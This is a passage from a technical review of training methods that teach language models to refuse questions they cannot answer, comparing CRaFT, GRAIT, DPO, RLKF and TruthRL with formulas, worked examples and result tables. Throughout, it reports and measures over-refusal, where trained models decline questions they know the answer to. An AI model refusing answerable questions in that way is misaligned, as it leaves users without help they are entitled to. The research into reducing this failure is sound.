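In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model ranks its own responses and then trains on the resulting pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model fell in the third round. The same happened to a baseline that used a language model as the judge. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may be part of the cause.

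If that explanation also holds for refusal, a developer who relabels between rounds should use new questions each time. Otherwise, the model may memorize the answers to the training questions, and the new labels would then overstate how much it knows about other questions.

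## Choosing and weighting refusal examples by their gradients

CRaFT picks training questions based on the model's answers. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which shares five authors with CRaFT, instead uses how each question would change the model's parameters. It keeps the refusal examples that seem to teach refusal best, then gives less weight to those likely to cause over-refusal.

### What a gradient measures

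A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on an example would rise if that weight increased slightly. Plain gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_a$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient for training example $a$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss on another example, $b$, then changes by about

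$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, \langle g_a, g_b\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_a, g_b\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Training on $a$ lowers the loss on $b$ if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. For gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3), the inner product is 5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on $b$ by about 0.05. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation to trace a model's prediction back to individual training examples.

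The approximation saves a lot of compute because it needs only one gradient per question. Measuring the effects directly would require training on each example separately and retesting every other question each time. GRAIT also borrows two shortcuts from *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data. It computes gradients only for the LoRA weights, which for Llama-2-7B are less than 2% of the size of the full model, and then compresses these gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products.

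### How GRAIT selects and weights questions

GRAIT first splits the questions into known and unknown by correctness, as CRaFT does, with a threshold of 0.5.

Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on "I don't know" as a response to question $x$. GRAIT averages it over all unknown questions to get $\bar g_U$ and over all known questions to get $\bar g_K$. The first average represents wanted refusals, and the second represents over-refusal. The "refusal influence" of an unknown question is

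$$I_{\text{ref}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar g_U\rangle$$

GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest values. It keeps the known questions with the highest correctness, without using gradients to choose them. The mix again has four refusals for every answer, with 5,000 examples from MMLU or 10,000 from TriviaQA.

The "stable influence" subtracts the effect on known questions:

$$I_{\text{sta}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar g_U - \bar g_K\rangle$$

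GRAIT turns this into a weight for each selected refusal example:

$$\omega(x) = \frac{e^{I_{\text{sta}}(x)/\tau}}{\text{mean of } e^{I_{\text{sta}}/\tau} \text{ over the selected refusal examples}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05 in the main experiments, and a lower value makes the weights more unequal. Fine-tuning multiplies the loss on each refusal example by its weight, while answer examples keep a weight of 1. The paper describes the refusal weights as summing to 1, but its formula makes them average 1, so weighting shifts emphasis among the refusals without changing their total weight.

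This example uses two of the unknown questions from the earlier CRaFT example, and all its gradients are invented. Suppose these two questions are the only ones selected, with $\bar g_U = (0.4, 0.2)$ and $\bar g_K = (0.4, 0.1)$.

| Question | $g(x)$ | $I_{\text{ref}}$ | Effect on known questions | $I_{\text{sta}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the largest city in Kazakhstan? | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
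| Who designed Helsinki Central Station? | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.29 |

The Kazakhstan question ranks higher for selection but gets a lower weight, because training on it would encourage refusal of known questions almost as much as of unknown ones. This pattern is plausible when the model keeps giving the same false answer to a question, since it may process that question much like a known one. If real gradients behave this way, GRAIT gives less weight to refusal examples that would correct stable false beliefs.

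### In-domain results

The table gives THS for GRAIT, two earlier methods and two partial versions of GRAIT. R-Tuning here is again the correctness-only baseline.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B-chat, MMLU | Llama-2-7B-chat, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 20.4 | −0.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| CRaFT | 34.0 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| GRAIT | 36.4 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
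| GRAIT without selection | 20.9 | −0.2 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| GRAIT without weighting | 35.5 | 17.4 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

GRAIT scores highest in all four settings. However, the TriviaQA scores for CRaFT come from a rerun with LoRA, and the scores in CRaFT's own paper, 21.5 and 23.3, are higher than GRAIT's.

The size of the improvement also depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GRAIT refuses 42.7% of the questions, compared with 37.1% for CRaFT. It gives 2.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 2.9 fewer correct ones. GRAIT has the higher THS because the metric subtracts about two points for each wrong answer, but with a penalty of one point the two methods score about the same. The result for Llama-2-7B-chat on MMLU is more convincing, because wrong answers fall from 36.4% to 27.1% while correct answers fall only from 43.9% to 43.5%.

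Weighting adds between 0.1 and 1.4 points of THS. It raises the share of correct answers by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points in all four settings, and wrong answers rise by at most 0.6 points. This is the intended effect, but it is small, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. They also tried other temperatures on MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Temperatures from 0.01 to 0.1 all scored about 36.5. A temperature of 1, which makes the weights nearly equal, scored 35.5, the same as no weighting.

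### Which known questions to keep

Removing the selection step lowers performance by up to 18.7 points, far more than removing the weights does. But without that step, GRAIT follows R-Tuning for the whole data-selection stage, which presumably changes the choice of known questions as well as unknown ones, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients.

A separate test on MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct varied only the known questions. The first three result columns are percentages of all test questions.

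| Known questions kept | Correct | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness (GRAIT) | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 36.4 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 |

GRAIT scores no better than R-Tuning when its known questions are chosen at random, even though it still selects unknown questions by their gradients. Almost all of its advantage in this setting therefore depends on choosing the clearest known questions, which doesn't require gradients. The paper doesn't test those known questions with randomly chosen unknown ones, which would show whether selecting unknown questions by their gradients helps.

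The question counts support the same conclusion. CRaFT counted 5,175 unknown MMLU questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the same threshold. If GRAIT started from the same pool and chose 4,000 of these questions, it kept more than three-quarters of them. It chose only 1,000 of about 8,900 known questions. Gradient selection could help more on TriviaQA, where the pool of unknown questions is several times larger than the 8,000 refusals needed, but the GRAIT paper doesn't test the choice of known questions there.

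Zhu and colleagues suggest that less clear known questions resemble the unknown ones, so the model gets conflicting labels and doesn't learn to refuse effectively. Alternatively, keeping only the clearest known questions may raise the confidence the model needs before it answers. The training data would then contain no examples of answering with moderate confidence, and the model may learn to refuse in those cases. The fall in correct answers from 61.4% to 50.4% also fits this explanation. By these figures, keeping the clearest known questions beats a random choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.8 times the credit for a correct one.

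### Problems with the theory

GRAIT's derivation assumes that training and test questions come from the same distribution. This assumption is reasonable in-domain, but the derivation gives no reason to expect the selected examples to work in a held-out domain.

A second assumption is that the average gradients for answers and for refusals are nearly at right angles, so training on one has little effect on the loss for the other. On MMLU with Llama-2-7B-chat, the inner product of the two average gradients was 0.008, while that of the average answer gradient with itself was 0.103.

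To derive the weights, Zhu and colleagues also assume that anything that lowers the loss on a refusal to a known question raises the loss on the correct answer by the same amount. Cross-entropy doesn't behave this way. Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.40 and lowers that of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.56. The refusal loss falls by about 3.7, but the answer loss rises by only about 0.5. The assumption also contradicts their previous one, that the gradients of the two losses are at right angles, because losses that always changed by opposite amounts would have opposite gradients. The weighting rule is still a sensible way to discourage over-refusal, but it doesn't follow from the stated objective.

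The approximation also describes one small step of plain gradient descent on a single example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this unrealistic because real training uses batches. GRAIT computes its weights from one set of gradients and uses them for three passes over the data, although each update changes the gradients. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat training as static. *LESS* accounts better for real training. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, it combines estimates from several checkpoints and adjusts them for Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each update using past gradients.

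*LESS* also compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. GRAIT uses an inner product, which grows with length, and the gradient for "I don't know" tends to be longest when the model assigns that response a low probability. GRAIT's ranking may therefore favour questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, whether or not they are the best examples of missing knowledge.

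### Can over-refusal be removed?

Zhu and colleagues compared each refusal example's estimated effect on refusing unknown questions with its effect on refusing known ones. On MMLU, the correlation between the two effects was 0.886. They conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself. Every refusal example has the same target, so much of each example's gradient probably makes "I don't know" more likely after any question. A larger gradient also increases both effects. Even so, the correlation helps explain why weighting achieves so little, since few examples teach the wanted refusals without the unwanted ones. It doesn't rule out a method that changes the targets or the training objective.

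Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also found that changing the weights of examples has little effect. They estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected whether four open-weight models refused unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise. Doubling the weight of selected examples or deleting them had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as refusals worked much better. With OLMo2-7B, rewriting the examples that seemed most harmful to refusal raised the share of unanswerable questions refused from 46.9% to 63.3%, compared with 50.2% for rewriting random examples. But the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%.

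GRAIT's selection step resembles rewriting because it decides which questions get refusals as targets. But Luo and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate that accounts for how gradients change as the weights move. On their smallest model, they also tried several simpler selection methods, including the plain inner product that GRAIT uses, and most did little better than random selection. They didn't test GRAIT itself, and a question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model doesn't know.

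*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed weights by recalculating them during reinforcement learning. It adjusts the credit for refusing a question according to how often the current model's attempts at it are correct.

GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone*, chooses clear examples without gradients. It keeps the quarter of questions farthest from its probe's boundary between known and unknown. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B trained on these questions scored 77.6 on a measure combining answer and refusal quality, compared with 74.6 when trained on questions at middle distances and 73.2 when trained on the nearest quarter. A simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten, scored 76.2. R-Tuning with no filter scored 75.0, so the simpler filter achieved, without a probe, a little under half of GeoDe's gain. The paper doesn't compare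 GeoDe with GRAIT or CRaFT.

*Purging the Gray Zone* also reports a trade-off between over-refusal and wrong answers. With the training set fixed at 20,000 examples, increasing the share of known questions led to more correct answers but more wrong ones too. The paper concludes that refusal fine-tuning can't eliminate both problems. However, changing the mix may mostly move the model's cut-off for answering, so this experiment can't show how far a better method could reduce both.

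## Preference training on answers and refusals

Methods that select or weight examples still train the model on a single target response for each question. Preference training uses two responses to each question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Building the pairs

For a known question, the preference pair ranks a correct answer above a refusal. For an unknown question, it ranks a refusal above a wrong answer that the model itself produced, since making an answer less likely achieves little if the model would never have given it.

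A developer still has to decide which questions count as known, usually based on the model's expected accuracy. Cheng and colleagues count a question as known only if every sampled answer is correct. Xu and colleagues treat questions with some correct and some incorrect answers as a separate case. In the table, ">" means "preferred to".

| Sampled answers that are correct | Strict rule | Three-way rule |
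|---|---|---|
| All | correct answer > refusal | correct answer > refusal |
| Some | refusal > wrong answer | correct answer > wrong answer |
| None | refusal > wrong answer | refusal > wrong answer |

In the earlier example, the model named Daniel Barenboim three times in ten and Colin Davis four. The strict rule ranks a refusal above "Colin Davis", while the three-way rule ranks "Daniel Barenboim" above it. Under the three-way rule, no pair for such a question contains a refusal, so the training data has no direct evidence about whether the model should refuse it.

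Supervised training on a fixed refusal makes the refusal more likely and all other responses together less likely, but the loss doesn't depend on which of them lose probability. A preference pair specifically penalizes the wrong answer. This difference probably matters more for questions the model can answer. Supervised training on those questions makes the correct answer more likely but doesn't specifically penalize refusal, whereas a pair that prefers the correct answer to a refusal does.

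Later systems use the same two kinds of pair. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a contest entry that combines these pairs with supervised refusal training and a reward that ranks refusals below right answers and above wrong ones. The contest deducted a point for each wrong answer. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) applies the idea to software tools, using pairs that favour admitting that a required tool is missing over inventing a result, and using an available tool over needlessly refusing.

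### The DPO loss

The older way to learn from pairs has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

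Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward, the model $\pi$ that best balances a high score against staying close to the reference satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same question. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

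$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$D$ is the set of $|D|$ preference pairs, and $h_\theta$ measures how far training has moved a response's log-probability. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. With a smaller $\beta$, the probabilities have to change more to reach the same loss.

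Suppose the model doesn't know who designed Helsinki Central Station and tends to name Alvar Aalto. The numbers below are made-up values for the natural logarithm of each whole response's probability.

| Response | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (preferred) | −12 | −3 | +9 |
| "Alvar Aalto" (rejected) | −4 | −9 | −5 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss after training is

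$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1 \times 9 - 0.1 \times (-5)\big) = -\log\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.220$$

Rafailov and colleagues also show that the size of each update depends on how badly the model orders the pair. In this example, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

The loss has fallen by two-thirds, but a log-probability of −3 is a probability of only 5%, so the model in the example would still rarely produce this refusal. The loss would also be 0.220 if the refusal's log-probability had fallen from −12 to −15 and the wrong answer's from −4 to −21. Both responses would then be less likely than before, and the model would produce a different response, perhaps naming another architect.

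*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a related problem with refusals of harmful requests in Hausa. Adding DPO after supervised training cut the false refusal rate to 0.110, and the model still refused every harmful request. But 94–95% of the refusals were of low linguistic quality, because the loss rewards making a refusal more likely than its alternative, regardless of how well it is written.

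### How a shared refusal phrase spreads

Wrong answers differ from question to question, but the refusal is usually the same sentence or one of a few. The model can therefore lower the loss on unknown questions most easily by making refusals more likely after any question.

Known-question pairs counter this because they contain the same sentence as the rejected response. A short calculation shows how well they do so for a model that can't tell known questions from unknown ones. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a refusal, relative to the paired answer, by the same amount $c$ on every question. If a share $q$ of the pairs come from unknown questions, the average loss is

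$$-q\log\sigma(\beta c) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta c)$$

which is smallest when

$$c = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With equal numbers of known and unknown pairs, $c$ is zero, so refusing more often on every question does not lower the loss. With no known pairs, the loss keeps falling as $c$ grows. The four-to-one mix that Zhu and colleagues used for supervised training would be a poor choice here. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives $c \approx 13.9$, which makes refusals about a million times more likely relative to answers. Real training stops long before that point, but it would move toward it.

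Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts, shows what happens without such pairs. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined methods that train a model to answer questions about those facts with refusals such as "I don't know". One method is DPO with the refusal as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. They found that the models also became ignorant about things they should have remembered, even when training included an ordinary supervised loss on questions to keep answering. They added a loss that preserves those answers, which serves much the same purpose as known-question pairs.

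The wording of the refusal may matter too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written and model-generated refusals as preferred responses for training a model to refuse unsafe requests. Training on the human-written refusals, which the model had given a low probability, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on refusals that the same model had generated, using a system prompt that told it to refuse, had neither effect.

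But balanced pairs don't always prevent over-refusal. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) applies DPO to SmolLM2-1.7B with 2,774 pairs of both kinds. The questions come from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias in which "unknown" is the right option when the passage leaves the answer open. After training, the model chose "unknown" on 99.8% of the ambiguous questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 21.6%, compared with 55.4% for a model trained without refusal data. When it answered, it was right 63% of the time, the same as the other model, so it had not become better at choosing which questions to answer. After supervised training with just 1% refusals, accuracy on answerable questions was only 1.2%. The test is harsh because the model is small and the refusal examples came from different categories of question than the test.

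### Comparing methods on TriviaQA

Cheng and colleagues made the broadest early comparison of supervised and preference training for refusal. The model was Llama-2-7b-chat, and the questions came from TriviaQA, labelled by the strict rule unless stated otherwise. The supervised target for a known question was one of the model's own correct answers. They tested six methods:

- **Prompting** tells the untrained model to reply "I don't know" if it lacks the answer.
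- **Supervised tuning** trains on the fixed targets.
- **DPO** starts from a model that has had supervised tuning on half the data. The pairs come from that model's responses to the other half.
- **Best-of-ten selection** trains a reward model on pairs made in the same way. At test time, the supervised model gives ten responses, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The current model generates responses during training, and the same reward model scores them.
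- **Hindsight relabelling** is supervised tuning on labels from ten different thresholds, plus a set containing only refusals. An instruction before each question states a confidence level that corresponds to the threshold, so a user can later make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

The results below are percentages of the 11,313 test questions, of which 54.95% were unknown. The truthful rate is the sum of the two columns before it, and the last column is 54.95 minus the percentage of correct refusals.

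| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate | Unknown questions still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 25.4 |
| Supervised tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 8.8 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 16.4 |
| Best-of-ten selection | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 14.4 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 14.4 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 6.4 |

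DPO's rate of correct answers was almost 11 points higher than supervised tuning's, and its rate of correct refusals was about eight points lower. DPO also beat prompting on both measures, which supervised tuning did not do. Best-of-ten selection has the highest truthful rate, but it generates and scores ten responses to every question.

Part of DPO's advantage over supervised tuning may come from a lower confidence threshold for answering. A model that had been refusing too often could improve its truthful rate by answering more. Comparing the two models at the same refusal rate would show whether DPO also made the model better at judging what it knows. A score for the half-trained model from which DPO started would also help, because the supervised model in the table was trained on all the data.

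The DPO result depends on an addition to the loss. With the DPO loss alone, the model sometimes failed to produce the refusal sentence correctly, which can easily happen when the loss measures only relative probability. Cheng and colleagues therefore added the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, multiplied by 0.01. This raised the truthful rate from 66.14%, slightly below prompting, to 77.89%. Some of the increase may reflect scoring, because the program recognized refusals only by their exact wording. With a threshold of five correct answers in ten, the model produced the sentence correctly without the addition, which lowered the truthful rate from 74.28% to 72.39%.

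The labels also have to come from the model being trained. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7b-chat supervised training on labels made for another model, Baichuan2-7B-chat, its refusals of known questions rose from 19.24% to 36.37% of all test questions. Baichuan's labels contained more refusals, which explains some of the rise.

### A reward model trained on knowledge feedback

Xu and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF). "Knowledge feedback" means that a program builds the preference pairs by checking what the model knows, where ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgements. The method has three steps:

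1. Sample several answers to each question and build pairs by the three-way rule. If the model produced no refusal, use one of 50 that ChatGPT wrote.
2. Train a reward model on general data about which responses people find helpful, then on the new pairs.
3. Train the language model with PPO to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

For questions without an answer key, the program uses agreement among the model's sampled answers. If more than about half the samples give the same answer, the program ranks an answer above a refusal. Otherwise, it ranks the refusal higher. Like other labels based on agreement, these pairs can wrongly favor answering when the model repeats a false answer.

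The experiments use Llama 2-Chat 7B for both the language model and the reward model. The main task is arithmetic, with 10,000 questions for the reward model, 3,000 for PPO and 1,000 for testing. The first three result columns are percentages of the test questions, calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 40.4 |
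| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 48.8 |
| RLHF with a helpfulness reward | 27.4 | 40.9 | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| Supervised tuning | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 61.2 |
| RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | 56.5 |

RLKF gave by far the fewest wrong answers, but supervised tuning had the higher reliability score. Supervised tuning used the preferred responses as targets, and these are correct answers for any question the model solved at least once. It therefore seems to have improved the model's arithmetic as well as teaching it to refuse a little. If the penalty for a wrong answer is fixed, RLKF is the better choice when that penalty is more than about 0.8 times the credit for a correct answer.

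The trained model refused about 90% of multiplication problems but only 4% of addition problems. It was right on 83% of the multiplications it attempted, so it could identify some that it was able to solve. It still gave wrong answers to almost 23% of the addition problems. The large fall in errors therefore came more from recognizing hard kinds of problem than from spotting individual mistakes on easy ones.

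The researchers also tested RLKF on TriviaQA, training on 20,000 of its questions. Wrong answers fell from 38.8% to 18.1%, and correct answers from 58.9% to 50.1%. They didn't report a supervised model for TriviaQA, so it's unclear whether using the reward model improved on supervised training there.

The reward model's accuracy helps explain what PPO can achieve. Trained only on helpfulness data, it ranked 58.6% of the arithmetic test pairs correctly (chance is 50%). After training on knowledge feedback, it ranked 84.3% correctly. On GSM8K, for which training used no answer key, it ranked only 67.1% correctly, so it would reward the wrong behaviour in about one pair in three. The helpfulness reward model did much worse when the correct choice was to refuse, and on GSM8K it preferred the refusal to a wrong answer only 27.3% of the time. A developer who uses such a model as the reward will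 therefore tend to train the language model to guess.

Refusing whenever several sampled answers disagreed is much simpler than RLKF and performed about as well on arithmetic, with 37.9% correct answers, 20.1% wrong ones and a reliability of 62.3. But it takes about ten times as much compute at every use, while RLKF uses most of its compute during training.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO normally trains on a set of pairs that the developer builds beforehand, whereas PPO scores new responses from the current model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a compromise, iterative training, in which the developer repeatedly samples responses from the latest model, builds new pairs from them and trains the model on those pairs.

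Fresh samples should matter for refusal because the model's errors change during training. Once DPO has made "Alvar Aalto" unlikely, pushing it down further does nothing, and the model may have begun to name another architect, an error that a fresh sample would contain. A fresh sample could also contain a correct answer that the initial model rarely gave, which would help with stale labels, but only if the developer grades the new answers. PPO with a fixed reward model doesn't include this grading. The reward model learned from pairs that the developer built earlier, so its scores can reflect an outdated estimate of which questions the model can answer, even though the responses are new.

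On general tasks, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that training on new preference pairs from the updated model worked better than training on a fixed set. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also found that iterative DPO usually beats the fixed version, but his experiments suggest that a key reason is the separate preference model that iterative methods use to judge new responses. His alternative trains such a model first, then trains the language model on its judgements without repeated rounds. This matched iterative DPO on chat and other tasks with about 42% less training time.

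A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares fixed and fresh pairs for refusal. The closest evidence is the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, in which DPO with fixed pairs had a truthful rate 1.4 points higher than PPO with fresh samples. The test had more than 11,000 questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, but the two methods also differ in their loss, learning rate and use of a reward model. To isolate the effect of fresh samples, a developer would have to run DPO twice from the same supervised model, once with fixed pairs and once with fresh pairs graded against the answer key.

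### When supervised training has to come first

PPO can reward only responses that the model produces. A refusal with a log-probability of −12 would appear about once in 160,000 samples, so PPO would have almost no chance to reinforce it. Supervised training solves this by making refusals common enough to sample. Xu and colleagues could skip supervised training because their starting model already refused 45% of the arithmetic questions under a cautious prompt.

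With DPO, the model does not have to discover the refusal, because each pair contains one. But if the refusal starts out far less likely than the wrong answer, the loss can fall a long way before the refusal becomes the more likely of the two. In the Helsinki example, raising the refusal's log-probability from −12 to −9 and lowering the wrong answer's from −4 to −7 would cut the loss to 0.44, yet "Alvar Aalto" would still be more likely. Starting from a model that has learned to refuse makes the initial difference smaller. Rafailov and colleagues recommend also using the supervised model as the reference, since the pairs normally consist of its responses. Where no such model exists, they first train the reference to produce the preferred responses.

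Supervised refusal training also makes over-refusal worse. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to correct this in models that answer questions about images.

### Accuracy lost on newer models

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran RLKF on two models newer than Llama 2 as a baseline for their own method. They also trained a supervised baseline that they call R-Tuning, which assigns a refusal to a question only if none of 256 sampled answers is correct. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, averaged over four sets of questions. In half the settings, the model could consult retrieved documents. The THS figures are calculated from these averages, with the prompted model as the starting point.

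| Model and setting | Prompting, correct / wrong | R-Tuning, correct / wrong | RLKF, correct / wrong | R-Tuning THS | RLKF THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 16.5 / 39.1 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 31.3 / 18.7 | 8.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 24.9 / 34.7 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
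| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 37.0 / 35.4 | 6.1 | 12.3 |

RLKF lowered accuracy in all four settings, by 0.7 to 7.3 points, though wrong answers fell by much more. Without documents, its THS was close to zero, so its refusals were only slightly better than random refusals. It did considerably better with documents, perhaps because it is easier for the model to check whether the retrieved text contains an answer than to judge its own memory. RLKF beat the supervised baseline in three of the four settings.

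## Reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing

RLKF scores responses with a reward model, so that model's mistakes carry over into training. TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, uses an answer key instead of a reward model and gives each response one of three fixed rewards, depending on whether it is correct, a refusal or wrong.

### When answering pays

The break-even rule for scoring with a penalty extends to any three rewards. Call them $r_c$ for a correct answer, $r_a$ for a refusal and $r_w$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering brings $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w$ on average, which beats refusing when

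$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model's confidence is above 50%. If the other two rewards stay the same, a refusal reward of 0.5 raises this threshold to 75%, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 25%. The threshold depends only on where the refusal reward lies between the rewards for wrong and correct answers. If those are 0 and 1, for example, a refusal reward of 0.5 gives a threshold of 50%.

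Because the program grades the current model's responses, it doesn't rely on stored labels that could become outdated. On the *Norma* question, answering earns an average reward of −0.2 while the model is right 40% of the time, so refusing is better. Once the success rate reaches 70%, the average reward for answering is 0.4, and answering is better.

### Eight responses to one question

TruthRL and the other methods described here all use or adapt group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model gives a group of responses to each question, and a program standardizes their rewards:

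$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of responses, and $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO limits the size of each change, as PPO does, but it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

Suppose the model doesn't know who designed Helsinki Central Station and gives seven wrong answers and one refusal. Each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and the refusal gets 0, so the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The refusal's advantage is $0.875/0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal towards refusing.

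| Responses in the group | Correct answer's advantage | Refusal's advantage | Wrong answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | – | – | 0 |
| 7 wrong, 1 refusal | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 wrong, 1 correct, 2 refusals | 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 wrong, 5 correct, 2 refusals | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 7 correct, 1 refusal | 0.38 | −2.65 | – |

In these groups, refusing gains when fewer than half the attempts are correct and loses when more than half are, which matches the break-even rule.

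GRPO, like PPO, can't reinforce a refusal that the model never samples, which is why many methods begin with supervised refusal examples. Even a model that refuses a question 1% of the time will produce at least one refusal in only about 8% of groups of eight sampled responses.

### Questions with an answer and questions without one

A model can lack the answer to a question that people or other models could answer, such as the one about Helsinki Central Station. To recognize such a question, it must judge its own knowledge. Other questions have no answer because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, and the model must examine the question to recognize this. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$.

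Most of these methods train on questions that have answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varies the refusal reward on medical exam questions and competition mathematics. UCPO (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and TIAR (Pan and colleagues) change the credit for refusing during training. In Abstain-R1, however, about 30% of the questions used for reinforcement learning are unanswerable.

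| Method | Questions used in reinforcement learning | Does an answer exist? | Starting models | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | CRAG, a set of factual questions | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% |
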